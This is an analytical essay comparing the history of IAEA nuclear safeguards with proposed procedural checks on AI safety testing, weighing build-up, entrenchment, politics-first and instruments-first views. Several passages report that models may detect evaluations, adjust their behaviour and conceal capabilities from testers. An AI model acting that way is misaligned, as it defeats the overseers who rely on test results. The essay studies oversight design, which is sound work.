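# Do Weak Early Checks Lead to Strong Ones? Nuclear Verification History and AI Safety Procedures

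## What it means to check a procedure rather than a result

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The best-known example is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that states do not use civil nuclear material and facilities to make weapons. The IAEA's measures for doing this, called safeguards, began in the early 1960s with small reactors and now cover the whole civil nuclear industry in most countries.

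Governments may soon want something similar for AI. They could check fairly quickly whether developers did the safety training and testing they had agreed to do. Nobody has shown that this training and testing makes a model safe, so the check would be weak. A common reply is that nuclear inspection also started weak, and that the early inspections built the access, institutions and habits that stronger ones later relied on. The question is whether the nuclear record supports this reply and, if so, whether AI would follow the same course.

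### How verification works

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, defines verification as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". Verification usually begins with a declaration. In the nuclear case, a state tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds and where. The operator of each plant records the material that enters and leaves. Inspectors then compare these records with the state's reports, and both with the material itself.

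Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace all the IAEA's methods back to the hypothesis that a state that breaks its undertakings will leave anomalies, physical or on paper, which inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors detect none, the IAEA may conclude that the state is complying. That conclusion is only as reliable as the inspectors' chance of finding an anomaly if there had been one. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) therefore offers "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. It also counts on deterrence, since a government that expects early detection may decide against cheating, but it considers the size of that effect essentially unquantifiable.

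Verification does not include punishment. When the IAEA finds an apparent breach, it reports the matter to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council, and they decide what to do.

Safeguards specialists ask whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is accurate, and whether it is complete, meaning that it declared everything. An inspector can test correctness at the declared plant, using its records. Testing completeness is much harder, because somebody has to look for a plant that no one has mentioned. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a history and guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, write that until 1991 the system had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

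The distinction carries over to AI with little change. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and arrived at a similar division, in which a verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of large-scale computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. They point out that a verifier with a perfect set of tests could still be unaware of a model that ought to undergo them.

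### Procedures and outcomes

A procedural check confirms that a party took the agreed steps, whatever their effect, while an outcome check concerns what the agreement is meant to secure or prevent.

Nuclear verification includes both procedural and outcome checks. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards system, INFCIRC/66, requires a state to keep accounting and operating records for at least two years and allows inspectors to audit them. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text. The audit is a procedural check, and a state that cheated carefully could pass it. The monitoring stations of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) provide an outcome check. They detect the shock waves, sound or radioactive traces of nuclear explosions, which the treaty bans, so the check doesn't depend on a government's records.

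Much of nuclear inspection falls between these two. INFCIRC/66 pairs an audit of records with physical checks on the amount of nuclear material. An inspector who measures plutonium or highly enriched uranium is checking an ingredient that, in practice, every bomb needs, though missing material is not itself a bomb. Bytchkov and Carlson describe how the IAEA turned this into a working target. Inspectors should be able to detect, in good time, the diversion from a facility of one "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb.

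Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI developers must run specific tests of how far a new model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model on a large scale. A procedural check would establish whether the developer ran the required tests on the model it released, and ran them before release. An outcome check would establish whether the released model helps an amateur towards a weapon. Researchers could give the model to a group of amateurs under supervision and see how far they get. This kind of check can expose a danger more easily than it can rule one out, because a more patient user might succeed where these amateurs failed with the time and prompts they had.

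### Why checks on AI safety are mostly procedural

A developer can show an inspector its test scripts, logs and dated results, but it has no measurement of a model comparable to the weight of plutonium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the science of evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) is still in its early stages. They write that even if engineers could run tests securely and confirm which model is being tested, inspectors might still be unable to verify many important properties.

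Their own choice of subject illustrates the difficulty. They thought the ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development and deployment, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe. But they found the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped to discuss that goal properly, so they wrote about limits on the computing power used in training as a proxy. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still called existing evaluations limited. They also left the writing of good rules outside their scope. After a verifier confirms that a model scores below some level on a risk test, somebody still has to work out separately whether the score addresses the danger.

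AI models may behave differently when they are inspected, a problem nuclear inspectors do not have with plutonium. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reports that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not resolve the problem. Rost takes the finding from other researchers' work and uses it in an argument about political legitimacy, so the paper is not independent evidence for it. If the finding holds, a good test result may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise tests.

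The companies' own safety policies do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published policies of twelve AI companies. The weakest area in how the companies treat risk is assurance processes, the measures against loss of human control over a system. None of the twelve offers evidence that its assurance processes meet the relevant thresholds, and ten score 10 percent or below on spelling out the assumptions those processes need in order to work. The scores are based only on published policies, and a company may know more than it publishes. But an inspector who confirmed that one of these companies had followed its policy exactly would be confirming steps that nobody has publicly shown to work.

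Some arithmetic shows how much depends on that demonstration. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one new model in five is dangerous, that safe models always pass the agreed tests, and that inspectors verify without error that the developer ran them. Write *q* for the chance that a dangerous model passes. The chance that a model which has passed is nevertheless dangerous is then

0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8).

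If *q* is 0.05, this comes to about 1 percent. If *q* is 0.9, it comes to about 18 percent, hardly better than the initial 20 percent. The inspectors did the same work equally well in both cases. Calling today's AI safety procedures unvalidated means that nobody knows *q* for them, though the tests may be good.

### Narrow, shallow and indirect checks

People call a check weak for different reasons. A check is narrow if it covers few sites, shallow if inspectors get little access at the sites it covers, and indirect if they examine something only loosely related to the danger. A check can have one of these faults without the others. The CTBT's stations span the globe and detect explosions directly, but nobody can send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event until the treaty enters into force.

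The main limitation of INFCIRC/66 was its narrowness. It covered only the material and plants that a supplier had provided on condition of inspection or that a state had volunteered, plus any material these produced. A state could run an uninspected reactor alongside an inspected one without breaking its agreement. INFCIRC/66 was also somewhat shallow, because it limited the IAEA to the minimum information and inspection needed to do the job. Indirectness was much less of a problem, because inspectors could measure the material at the sites they visited.

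Checks on AI procedures are indirect, and they may also be narrow and shallow, depending on what governments negotiate. Even if every large developer signed up and opened every log, inspectors could confirm only that the developers had carried out the required steps. The value of those steps would still be unknown.

The difference between a narrow check and an indirect one may matter a good deal to the nuclear analogy. A narrow check can be widened by repeating it elsewhere. An inspector who can measure uranium in one plant can measure it in the next once the state allows access, so moving from INFCIRC/66 to a wider regime mostly requires consent. To improve an indirect check, someone has to find out what to measure, and auditing more logs is not enough by itself. On this view, the nuclear precedent may show how inspectors come to visit more places but rather little about how they come to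 examine the right thing.

Two considerations point the other way. First, nuclear inspectors also had to change what they examined. Bytchkov and Carlson recount that when the IAEA set out to find undeclared activity, it supplemented its mostly quantitative checks on state accounts with a broader analysis of all the relevant information about a state, whose results were qualitative. New permissions alone would not have been enough for that. Second, researchers may need developers' models and records to learn what to measure, in which case a procedural check could help bring about its own replacement. How much weight each consideration deserves depends on what happened in the nuclear case and what AI inspectors would get to see, not on definitions.

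### Access, institutions and habits

If an early regime helps a later one, it must do so by leaving something behind. The usual candidates are access, institutions and habits.

Access means the rights and practical arrangements that let inspectors reach sites, records and people. It includes administrative details as well as legal clauses. By 1961 the IAEA had a document on how to assign inspectors to a state, how to announce an inspection, and what immunities inspectors have. Mayhew and colleagues list multi-entry visas for inspectors among the reforms of 1997.

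Institutions are organisations, with their own staff, budgets and decision rules, that outlast the agreement they were created for. The IAEA was founded to spread civil nuclear technology and to ensure, so far as it could, that its own assistance served no military purpose. More than a decade later, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made it the inspector of every state without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty. The national offices that keep records of a country's nuclear material are institutions in the same sense.

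Habits are what the people in a regime expect of each other and know how to do. Bytchkov and Carlson write of a "safeguards culture" that includes governments, the nuclear industry and civil society as well as the IAEA. Before 1991, they say, an inspector's part in this culture was to know the IAEA's standard list of verification activities and the procedures that went with it at each plant. Inspectors who have learned to go through a plant's books properly have a skill that any later regime can use, but they may also have learned to think their job stops at the plant's fence. Bytchkov and Carlson expect some safeguards experts to have trouble accepting their analysis because it seems to contradict ideas those experts are used to.

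Any of these kinds of inheritance supports the case for weak early checks only if the later regime used it and could not easily have got it another way. For example, if governments could have founded an equally good inspectorate from scratch within a year, having the old one saved them at most a year.

### The nuclear sequence

Most of the dates below come from the IAEA glossary, and Mayhew and colleagues supply the entries for 1991 and 1996.

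- **1957:** The IAEA's founding statute enters into force.
- **1961:** The IAEA's Board of Governors approves a first safeguards system, limited to smaller reactors and research facilities.
- **1965:** The Board approves INFCIRC/66, and extends it to further kinds of plant in 1966 and 1968.
- **1970:** The NPT enters into force.
- **1971:** The Board approves INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities.
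- **1991:** Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme comes to light.
- **1996:** The CTBT opens for signature. It has yet to enter into force.
- **1997:** The Board approves the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), with wider declarations and wider access.

The list shows only the order of events, which is consistent with weak checks growing into strong ones. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the growth of nuclear verification to practical experience, new technology and, at times, the exposure of gaps. Of these, only practical experience clearly favours starting early with whatever checks are available. The inspections of the 1960s may have made the agreements of 1971 and 1997 more likely, or those agreements may have resulted from the bargain over the NPT and the shock of Iraq and would have come anyway. Even if the early inspections did matter, it is unclear whether checks on AI procedures,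 which are weak in a different respect, would have the same effect, and whether they could have it in much less than the 32 years between INFCIRC/66 and the Additional Protocol.

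## The case for starting with weak checks

The build-up view holds that starting with weak checks makes governments more likely to end up with strong ones, or to get them sooner, than waiting until strong checks are possible would.

Stated for inspections in general, the argument runs as follows.

1. States and companies grant modest access more readily than deep access.
2. Inspectors who already have some access can widen it more easily than newcomers can obtain it.
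3. A standing inspectorate gathers staff, methods and trust that a new body would need years to acquire.
4. Officials and firms get used to inspectors, and object less to the next request.

So an early start with weak checks makes a strong regime more likely, or brings it forward.

Nothing starts without a willingness to grant modest access. After that, a weak regime could become strong through wider access, a growing inspectorate or familiarity, and any one of these routes might be enough if it worked well. This makes the argument robust but hard to test, because if one route is shown not to work, defenders can point to another.

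For AI the argument needs something more, because wider access does not cure an indirect check. A defender therefore has to add a fifth premise:

5. Inspectors who check how developers train and test their models collect the material that researchers need to find out which tests detect danger.

Weak early checks could plausibly lead to stronger ones if inspectors keep detailed records. An agency with test results from several developers and reports of how their models later behaved in use could compare the two and begin to estimate how often dangerous models pass the tests. Signed statements alone would not be enough to make that estimate.

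### Who argues this about AI

Belfield (2024) makes the fullest version of this case in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance and spread the technology's benefits. He writes that its safeguards "could evolve incrementally over time", as the IAEA's did.

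Belfield sets out five phases. Government institutes test new models, the institutes build a network, international summits agree on safeguards, the agency begins to monitor compliance, and finally it tries out inspections of data centres. The monitoring starts with a very weak check of whether companies have published the documents they promised. An auditor might then check whether a company's security meets the standard in its own policy. He treats data centre inspections as a distant goal and notes that the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on a model for comprehensive inspections.

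He also expects weak checks to get stronger because the structures already in place "will generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Countries that bear the burden of a rule don't want others to undercut them, so they have a motive to tighten it. He therefore offers a mechanism as well as an analogy, but his historical support for the mechanism is brief, and he does not examine whether the IAEA's early safeguards caused its later ones.

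Belfield does not argue that checks on unvalidated procedures lead to outcome checks. In his international plan, the institutes test models first and the agency compares documents later, so the testing does not develop from the document checks. His plan for domestic rules comes closer, because companies first share the results of their own safety tests, then independent bodies run tests as well, and eventually regulators use the results to decide whether a company may release a model. But he expects the better tests to come from the institutes and standards bodies, not from reading the companies' reports.

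Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) defend a modest start on different grounds. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they write that verification mechanisms are "often imperfect to begin with, but can improve if iterated upon", and cite nuclear arms control as an example. They are describing improvements in the means of verifying whatever rule governments adopt, and they leave the content of rules about model behaviour to others.

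Scher and Thiergart warn that "one should not let perfect be the enemy of good", referring to mechanisms that a determined state might get around individually but that could work in combination. They also think effective verification could be "a catalyst for international agreements". On this view, good tools would make a treaty possible, which is different from a weak regime growing into a strong one.

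One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals is close to a check on an unvalidated procedure. Governments would agree on principles to train into their models, such as refusing to help anyone break a treaty, and inspectors would re-run part of the training to confirm that developers had used them. Scher and Thiergart think current training methods can't make models follow such principles reliably. They still consider the proposal worth pursuing because it could be cheap, but they don't claim that it would lead to anything stronger.

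Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for IAEA tools that people could adapt to AI now and expects verification to lay groundwork for later agreements, but takes no side on whether AI needs its own IAEA. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for doing preparatory research before governments are worried enough to act together. None of these works argues that checking unvalidated procedures leads to outcome checks. Defenders of that claim can cite them in support of starting early and tolerating gaps, but the fifth premise needs separate support.

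### What evidence would confirm or refute the premises

If states grant modest access more readily, more of them should accept the less demanding verification methods, and sooner. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods partly by how much cooperation they need from the inspected country, ranging from little or none to its approval. At the demanding end, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists on-site inspections and access to code and data centres, and notes that agreements have to balance such transparency against privacy. Belfield's account of the Cold War fits the premise, since Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence.

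The Chemical Weapons Convention fits this pattern less well. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes its "challenge inspections", which inspectors can launch at short notice when they suspect a member of cheating. States accepted these in the treaty itself, without first trying milder inspections under it. Its negotiators could, however, draw on decades of experience with nuclear inspections.

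A check that yields weak evidence may still require sensitive access. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector could check a limit on how data centres arrange their chips while learning almost nothing about the owner's work. To verify detailed rules on training, an inspector might need the training data and the algorithms. A company might therefore disclose a count of its chips more readily than the full logs of its safety tests, in which case safety procedures would not be the easiest place to start.

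If early access tends to widen, states that accepted early inspections should later have accepted wider ones sooner, or with less resistance, than similar states that had not. The premise would be doubtful if access grew only after a shock, and just as fast in states with no earlier inspections, or if access often collapsed. Wasil describes how Iran accepted extensive IAEA inspections in return for sanctions relief, under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which substantially weakened the deal. Iran's concessions were large from the start and part of a particular bargain, so they are an imperfect test of whether modest access widens. Still, inspectors' access can depend more on what a state gets in return than on how long they have had it.

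Governments could write a schedule for widening access into the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a few sites at first and reducing the number over time. Alternatively, a state could hand over a sealed digital record of its sensitive facilities, which it cannot alter afterwards, and open it after a delay that shrinks over the years. They warn that the record might contain a lie that nobody would discover until someone opened part of it. Such a schedule relies on a promise, not on a general tendency for access to grow, and governments can walk away from promises, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Iran deal.

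The IAEA's present size gives some support to the claim about a standing inspectorate. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states that year and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Nobody could assemble an operation of that size quickly, but size alone doesn't show that the early inspectorate helped the later one. The claim would be better supported if strong measures relied on the staff, laboratories or methods of the weak ones, and if bodies without a predecessor took longer to do comparable work. It would be weakened if the methods behind the strong measures came from outside.

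Harack and colleagues note that technical work on verifying nuclear arms went on at significant scale for many years before governments used it in agreements such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Governments might likewise get methods for verifying AI by paying for research, without running weak inspections in the meantime. Trust is harder to get through research alone. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage names credibility and access as the two key ingredients of such an agency. To be credible, its staff would have to be seen by nearly all parties as expert and interested only in the facts. An inspectorate probably has to carry out inspections for some time before the parties see its staff that way.

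Familiarity with inspections may not make an industry less resistant to new ones. Belfield mentions that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Drug makers had by then received domestic inspectors for decades, but they still opposed international inspectors looking for weapons. Firms may also learn to work around the rules. Harack and colleagues cite the chip maker NVIDIA, which built new chips specifically for the Chinese market after the United States limited its sales there, and they expect companies to respond to verification in similar ways.

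The Biological Weapons Convention, which began without inspections, also offers a rough comparison. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* reports that the treaty still has no formal inspection process, and that it failed to detect a secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed. The build-up view would lead us to expect this, since the treaty had no weak checks to build on. Another explanation is that biological weapons work is hard to tell from medical research, so governments never had a workable check to begin with. One treaty is not enough to show which explanation is right.

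The right evidence for the premise that procedural records help researchers learn what to measure would be a case in which inspectors gathered records to check compliance and researchers later used them to find out which steps worked. The premise would be much weaker if the better measurements usually came from people who had never seen the records.

### Why a weak check need not be useless

On the build-up view, a weak check can be worth starting because it can lead to better ones. This is the most direct reply to the objection that there is no point in confirming that developers followed a procedure if nobody knows whether the procedure works. The IAEA's first system could not have found a bomb programme outside the plants it covered, so someone who judged it only by the programmes it could detect might have advised against it. On the build-up view, that would have been bad advice, because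 the system made better ones possible.

A weak check can also do some good at once. Suppose that without inspectors, developers would skip the agreed tests for a share *s* of dangerous models. As before, let *q* be the chance that a dangerous model passes when its developer does run the tests, and suppose that developers hold back any model that fails. Then the chance that a dangerous model gets released is

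*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*

without inspection, and *q* with it. The difference is *s*(1 − *q*). If *s* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.5, inspection cuts the chance from 65 percent to 50 percent. If *q* is 0.9, it cuts the chance only from 93 percent to 90 percent. The gain disappears entirely only if the tests catch nothing or if nobody would have skipped them. The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores any harm from officials who relax because the inspectors found no violations.

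Checks can also reinforce each other. Harack and colleagues give the example of two mechanisms, one that a cheat has a 20 percent chance of getting past and another with a 5 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of getting past both is 1 percent. Independence is a strong condition, since a trick that defeats one check may help defeat the other. Combining checks also reduces only the chance of undetected cheating. A developer that honestly runs a poor test will satisfy both mechanisms every time, and adding a third would not lower *q*.

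Brundage describes a benefit that depends less on the quality of the tests. He would have an agency audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power against a "bare minimum" of safety and security standards, so that each developer knows the others are doing the basics and nobody feels forced to abandon caution to keep up. A rule that made every developer spend two months on testing would slow them all by two months even if the tests found nothing. Brundage does not think these audits would be enough to prevent international crises over AI. He gives the example of Iran, where war came although hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions.

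These immediate benefits may be small, and the first, *s*(1 − *q*), could be close to zero. A government that accepts a weak check mainly to get a stronger one later is relying on the premises about growth.

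## Three cases against relying on weak checks

People who doubt that weak checks grow into strong ones have different reasons. The entrenchment view is that weak checks become fixed and give false assurance. The politics-first view is that political conditions decide how strong verification is, and earlier checks make little difference. The instruments-first view is that governments should put their early effort into measuring what matters rather than attesting procedures. These views conflict with one another as well as with the build-up view. For instance, if political conditions decide how strong verification is, good instruments won't help much either.

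### Weak checks that become fixed

The entrenchment argument has three premises.

1. The first rules become the limit of what inspectors may ask for, because the inspected parties hold them to it.
2. Clean reports make officials less watchful.
3. Where nobody can measure the danger, an agency can have inspectors, reports and a governing board and still learn little about it.

An early regime for AI procedures could therefore leave governments with weak rules and less appetite for replacing them.

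Nuclear inspection gives some support to the first premise, that first rules stick. INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, let the IAEA ask only for the minimum information it needed, and inspectors working under such agreements concentrated on declared plants until Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991. Likewise, a company that had agreed to show its test logs could cite that agreement to refuse a request for the model itself. But if first rules stick, strong first rules should stick too. The premise is therefore a reason to bargain hard over the opening terms, and it supports waiting only if waiting would bring better ones. Developers may also get used to going uninspected in the meantime.

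Weak commitments can also get weaker. Rost describes how the AI company Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as a weakening, while no outside body had the power to demand a justification. The example is only suggestive, because a company can change its own policy far more easily than governments can change a treaty. Still, it shows a danger different from entrenchment, and a binding rule would reduce that danger.

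The premise about watchfulness matters more when the tests are bad. As before, *s* is the share of dangerous models whose developers would skip the tests without inspection, and *q* the chance that a dangerous model passes. Suppose that regulators or independent researchers would catch a share *v* of the dangerous models that get released, before they do harm, and that clean inspection reports lower this share to *w*. The chance that a dangerous model gets through everything is then

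(*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*)(1 − *v*)

without inspection, and *q*(1 − *w*) with it. Take *s* as 0.3 and *v* as 0.5. If *q* is 0.5, inspection does more good than harm unless *w* falls below 0.35. If *q* is 0.9, inspection starts doing net harm once *w* falls below about 0.48. With poor tests, then, a very slight loss of vigilance is enough to cancel the benefit.

The numbers are invented, and the premise is a guess about how officials behave. Officials might instead respond to a first inspection report by asking what else the inspectors should examine. Much would depend on how the report was worded. An inspectorate could report that a developer ran the required tests and that nobody knows how much passing them shows, though ministers might remember only that the tests were run.

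Rost argues that AI has no equivalent of the measurements nuclear inspectors rely on. He rates the IAEA's accountability as strong because its inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope proportions and detect traces of fissile material. Tests of an AI model, he says, can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. He adds that a nuclear inspector does not need to be as capable as the thing inspected, whereas someone judging an AI model's capabilities does. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" that do not solve these problems would copy the institution without the measurements that make its findings useful.

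Many others have made related objections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, including that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that institutions respond slowly to a fast-moving technology.

Rost's claim that the inspector must match the model seems too strong. An examiner can often recognise a correct answer that she could not have found herself, and supervisors can see whether a group of amateurs got further with a model's help. These checks fail when a model hides what it can do, because the examiner then has no answer to mark. Rost's ratings are also one person's judgements on six cases, as he acknowledges. But his main point threatens the build-up view's fifth premise, that procedural records help researchers learn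 which tests detect danger. If models conceal their abilities in tests, an archive of test results will contain the resulting errors.

The build-up view's best reply is that governments can write revision into the rules. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, describe a form of international governance that is open to participation and in which participants continually revise what they do. Regulators already do something similar on a small scale. Rost mentions that the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of machine-learning medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make, and reviews a device again if its maker goes beyond them. An AI agreement could similarly require a new list of tests every year and lapse if the parties failed to agree on one. This would weaken the premise that first rules become the limit, but it would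 not help with measurement, because the parties could revise the list every year without learning whether any test on it works.

### States accept what their interests allow

The politics-first view rests on a well-developed theory that came out of a debate among political scientists about why states keep their treaties. In the early 1990s some scholars observed that states usually comply with little enforcement, and concluded that better management was the way to more ambitious cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals and in one that hasn't, finds no difference, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. States choose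 their treaties too, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties require little.

They measure this by a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. With depth defined in this way, the politics-first argument runs:

1. States mostly sign shallow agreements, which they can keep without much enforcement.
2. As an agreement gets deeper, a state gains more by cheating, so the others need a stronger threat to deter it.
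3. Whether governments will accept that depends on their interests, which change with technology, prices and domestic politics.
4. A good record under a shallow agreement is therefore poor evidence that a deep one will follow.

Downs and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and could agree to lower it. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5 percent interest rate, but the same pattern can appear wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complied.

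Arms control seems to fit. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans had none under construction. The next one, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later treaties on intermediate-range missiles (INF) and strategic arms (START) look like counterexamples because they made real cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so nobody can say how much of the cuts would have happened anyway. This explanation is more convincing for START, signed in 1991, than for the INF treaty, signed in 1987.

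A later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998), challenges a claim close to the build-up view. Its supporters, whom Downs calls transformationalists, hold that regimes without strong enforcement attract more states and move them towards deeper cooperation through discussion and shared information. He reports a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, and evidence from 21 such agreements that the promised deepening does not reliably happen. The correlation doesn't show whether enforcement made the deep agreements possible or whether governments that wanted depth also wanted enforcement. Environmental treaties are also very different from weapons inspection.

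Downs and colleagues propose that a regime might instead start by admitting only states that will rarely need to break its rules. These members could set and enforce a demanding standard, and the gain might outweigh the loss from excluding other states. This would explain why many deep regimes have few members. However, they write "We do not know" about whether states really have to choose between depth and breadth. Downs's 1998 article adds some evidence that strong enforcement hinders later expansion less than its critics say, which makes it more plausible to start deep with a few states and let others join.

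In AI, the few members of an agreement largely have to be the states with the most advanced technology. An agreement on the most advanced models would achieve little without the United States and China, however tempted either may be to break it. A club of willing states might set excellent standards, but the developers who most need to follow them would be in other countries.

Politics may also decide how much verification counts as enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement about how much doubt it could tolerate, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Daley argues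 that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Hatz reports a similar view from Boudreaux, that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

The politics-first argument also has weaknesses. Depth is a property of a treaty's rules, while the strength of verification depends on the evidence inspectors collect, so a shallow treaty can have intrusive inspections. A theory of why states avoid deep rules therefore doesn't directly explain why they accept or refuse inspectors. To explain that, the theory needs the plausible but additional assumption that parties to a deep agreement have more reason to suspect each other and so want better evidence.

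Appeals to a state's interests can also explain too much, because they fit whether the state accepts inspectors or refuses them. The claim has content only if someone can identify the interests beforehand, and Downs and colleagues admit that a state's preferences are notoriously hard to observe directly. Their best examples of steady deepening, trade and European integration, also look rather like build-up. The world trade regime began with a dispute system that led to sanctions only once, expanded over successive rounds of negotiation, and later acquired a system that authorises retaliation almost automatically. Enforcement grew along with depth, as their theory predicts, but the regime had started without much of it.

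Defenders of the build-up view can reply that interests change while a regime is running. Bodansky's *A Tale of Two Architectures* (2012) made a similar argument about climate negotiations. He thought pledges that countries set for themselves were unlikely to cut emissions enough, but would give countries time to learn and develop trust in the system, and would help lay a foundation for stronger action. This was an expectation rather than a finding, and it answers the politics-first view only if experience of the weak regime is what changes governments' minds.

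A more modest reply accepts that politics determines when strong checks become possible. Hatz summarises work by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led great powers to discuss plans for international control that would normally have seemed extreme. If such opportunities are brief, what governments can agree on during one may depend on which inspectors and methods already exist. In the 1940s there was no inspectorate to build on, and governments reached no agreement. But the Soviet Union also saw the American plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and an existing inspectorate would not have removed that objection.

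### Measure something physical first

*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, makes an instruments-first argument. It argues that no developer or country can slow down alone without giving competitors an advantage, so a slowdown requires an agreement. Unless the parties can check on each other, each will suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat in turn. They could check a cap on the computing power that developers use to train new models. Governments should therefore fund research now into how to check such a cap, and test the methods in working data centres, for example by monitoring their electricity use.

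Australia's part in the nuclear test ban, the commentary's precedent, supports its argument less than it seems to. Australia has no frontier AI laboratory to protect, just as it had no nuclear weapons in 1996, when a consensus rule allowed a single state to block the text of the CTBT. Australia rescued the text by taking it to the United Nations General Assembly. It also hosts 21 facilities of the treaty's International Monitoring System, the third-largest number in any country, and the commentary credits this investment with giving it technical skill and political standing. But the rescue was a diplomatic manoeuvre, and the treaty has still not entered into force. The stations may have helped in other ways, but that is a separate claim.

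The most detailed instruments-first plan is a draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their plan, inspectors would verify limits on computing. They reject having regulators license safe development because nobody, regulators included, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

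The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, a limit that some models released in 2025 had already exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factories, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary chip registration would give enough assurance, since some owners would refuse and rival governments wouldn't trust each other's figures.

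A count of operations is much firmer evidence than a safety test, but it is only indirectly related to the danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the limits low. A computing cap has an advantage over an unvalidated procedure because governments can allow for their ignorance by lowering the cap, though this means giving up useful models. If a safety test measures the wrong thing, requiring a higher score may not make anyone safer.

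The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so at that rate, a run at the lower threshold could in a little over four years produce a model that today requires a run at the upper one. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and verify the restriction through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. For permitted runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would confirm that developers used only approved methods. So even this plan includes a procedural check, and verifying a ban on research looks harder than reading test logs.

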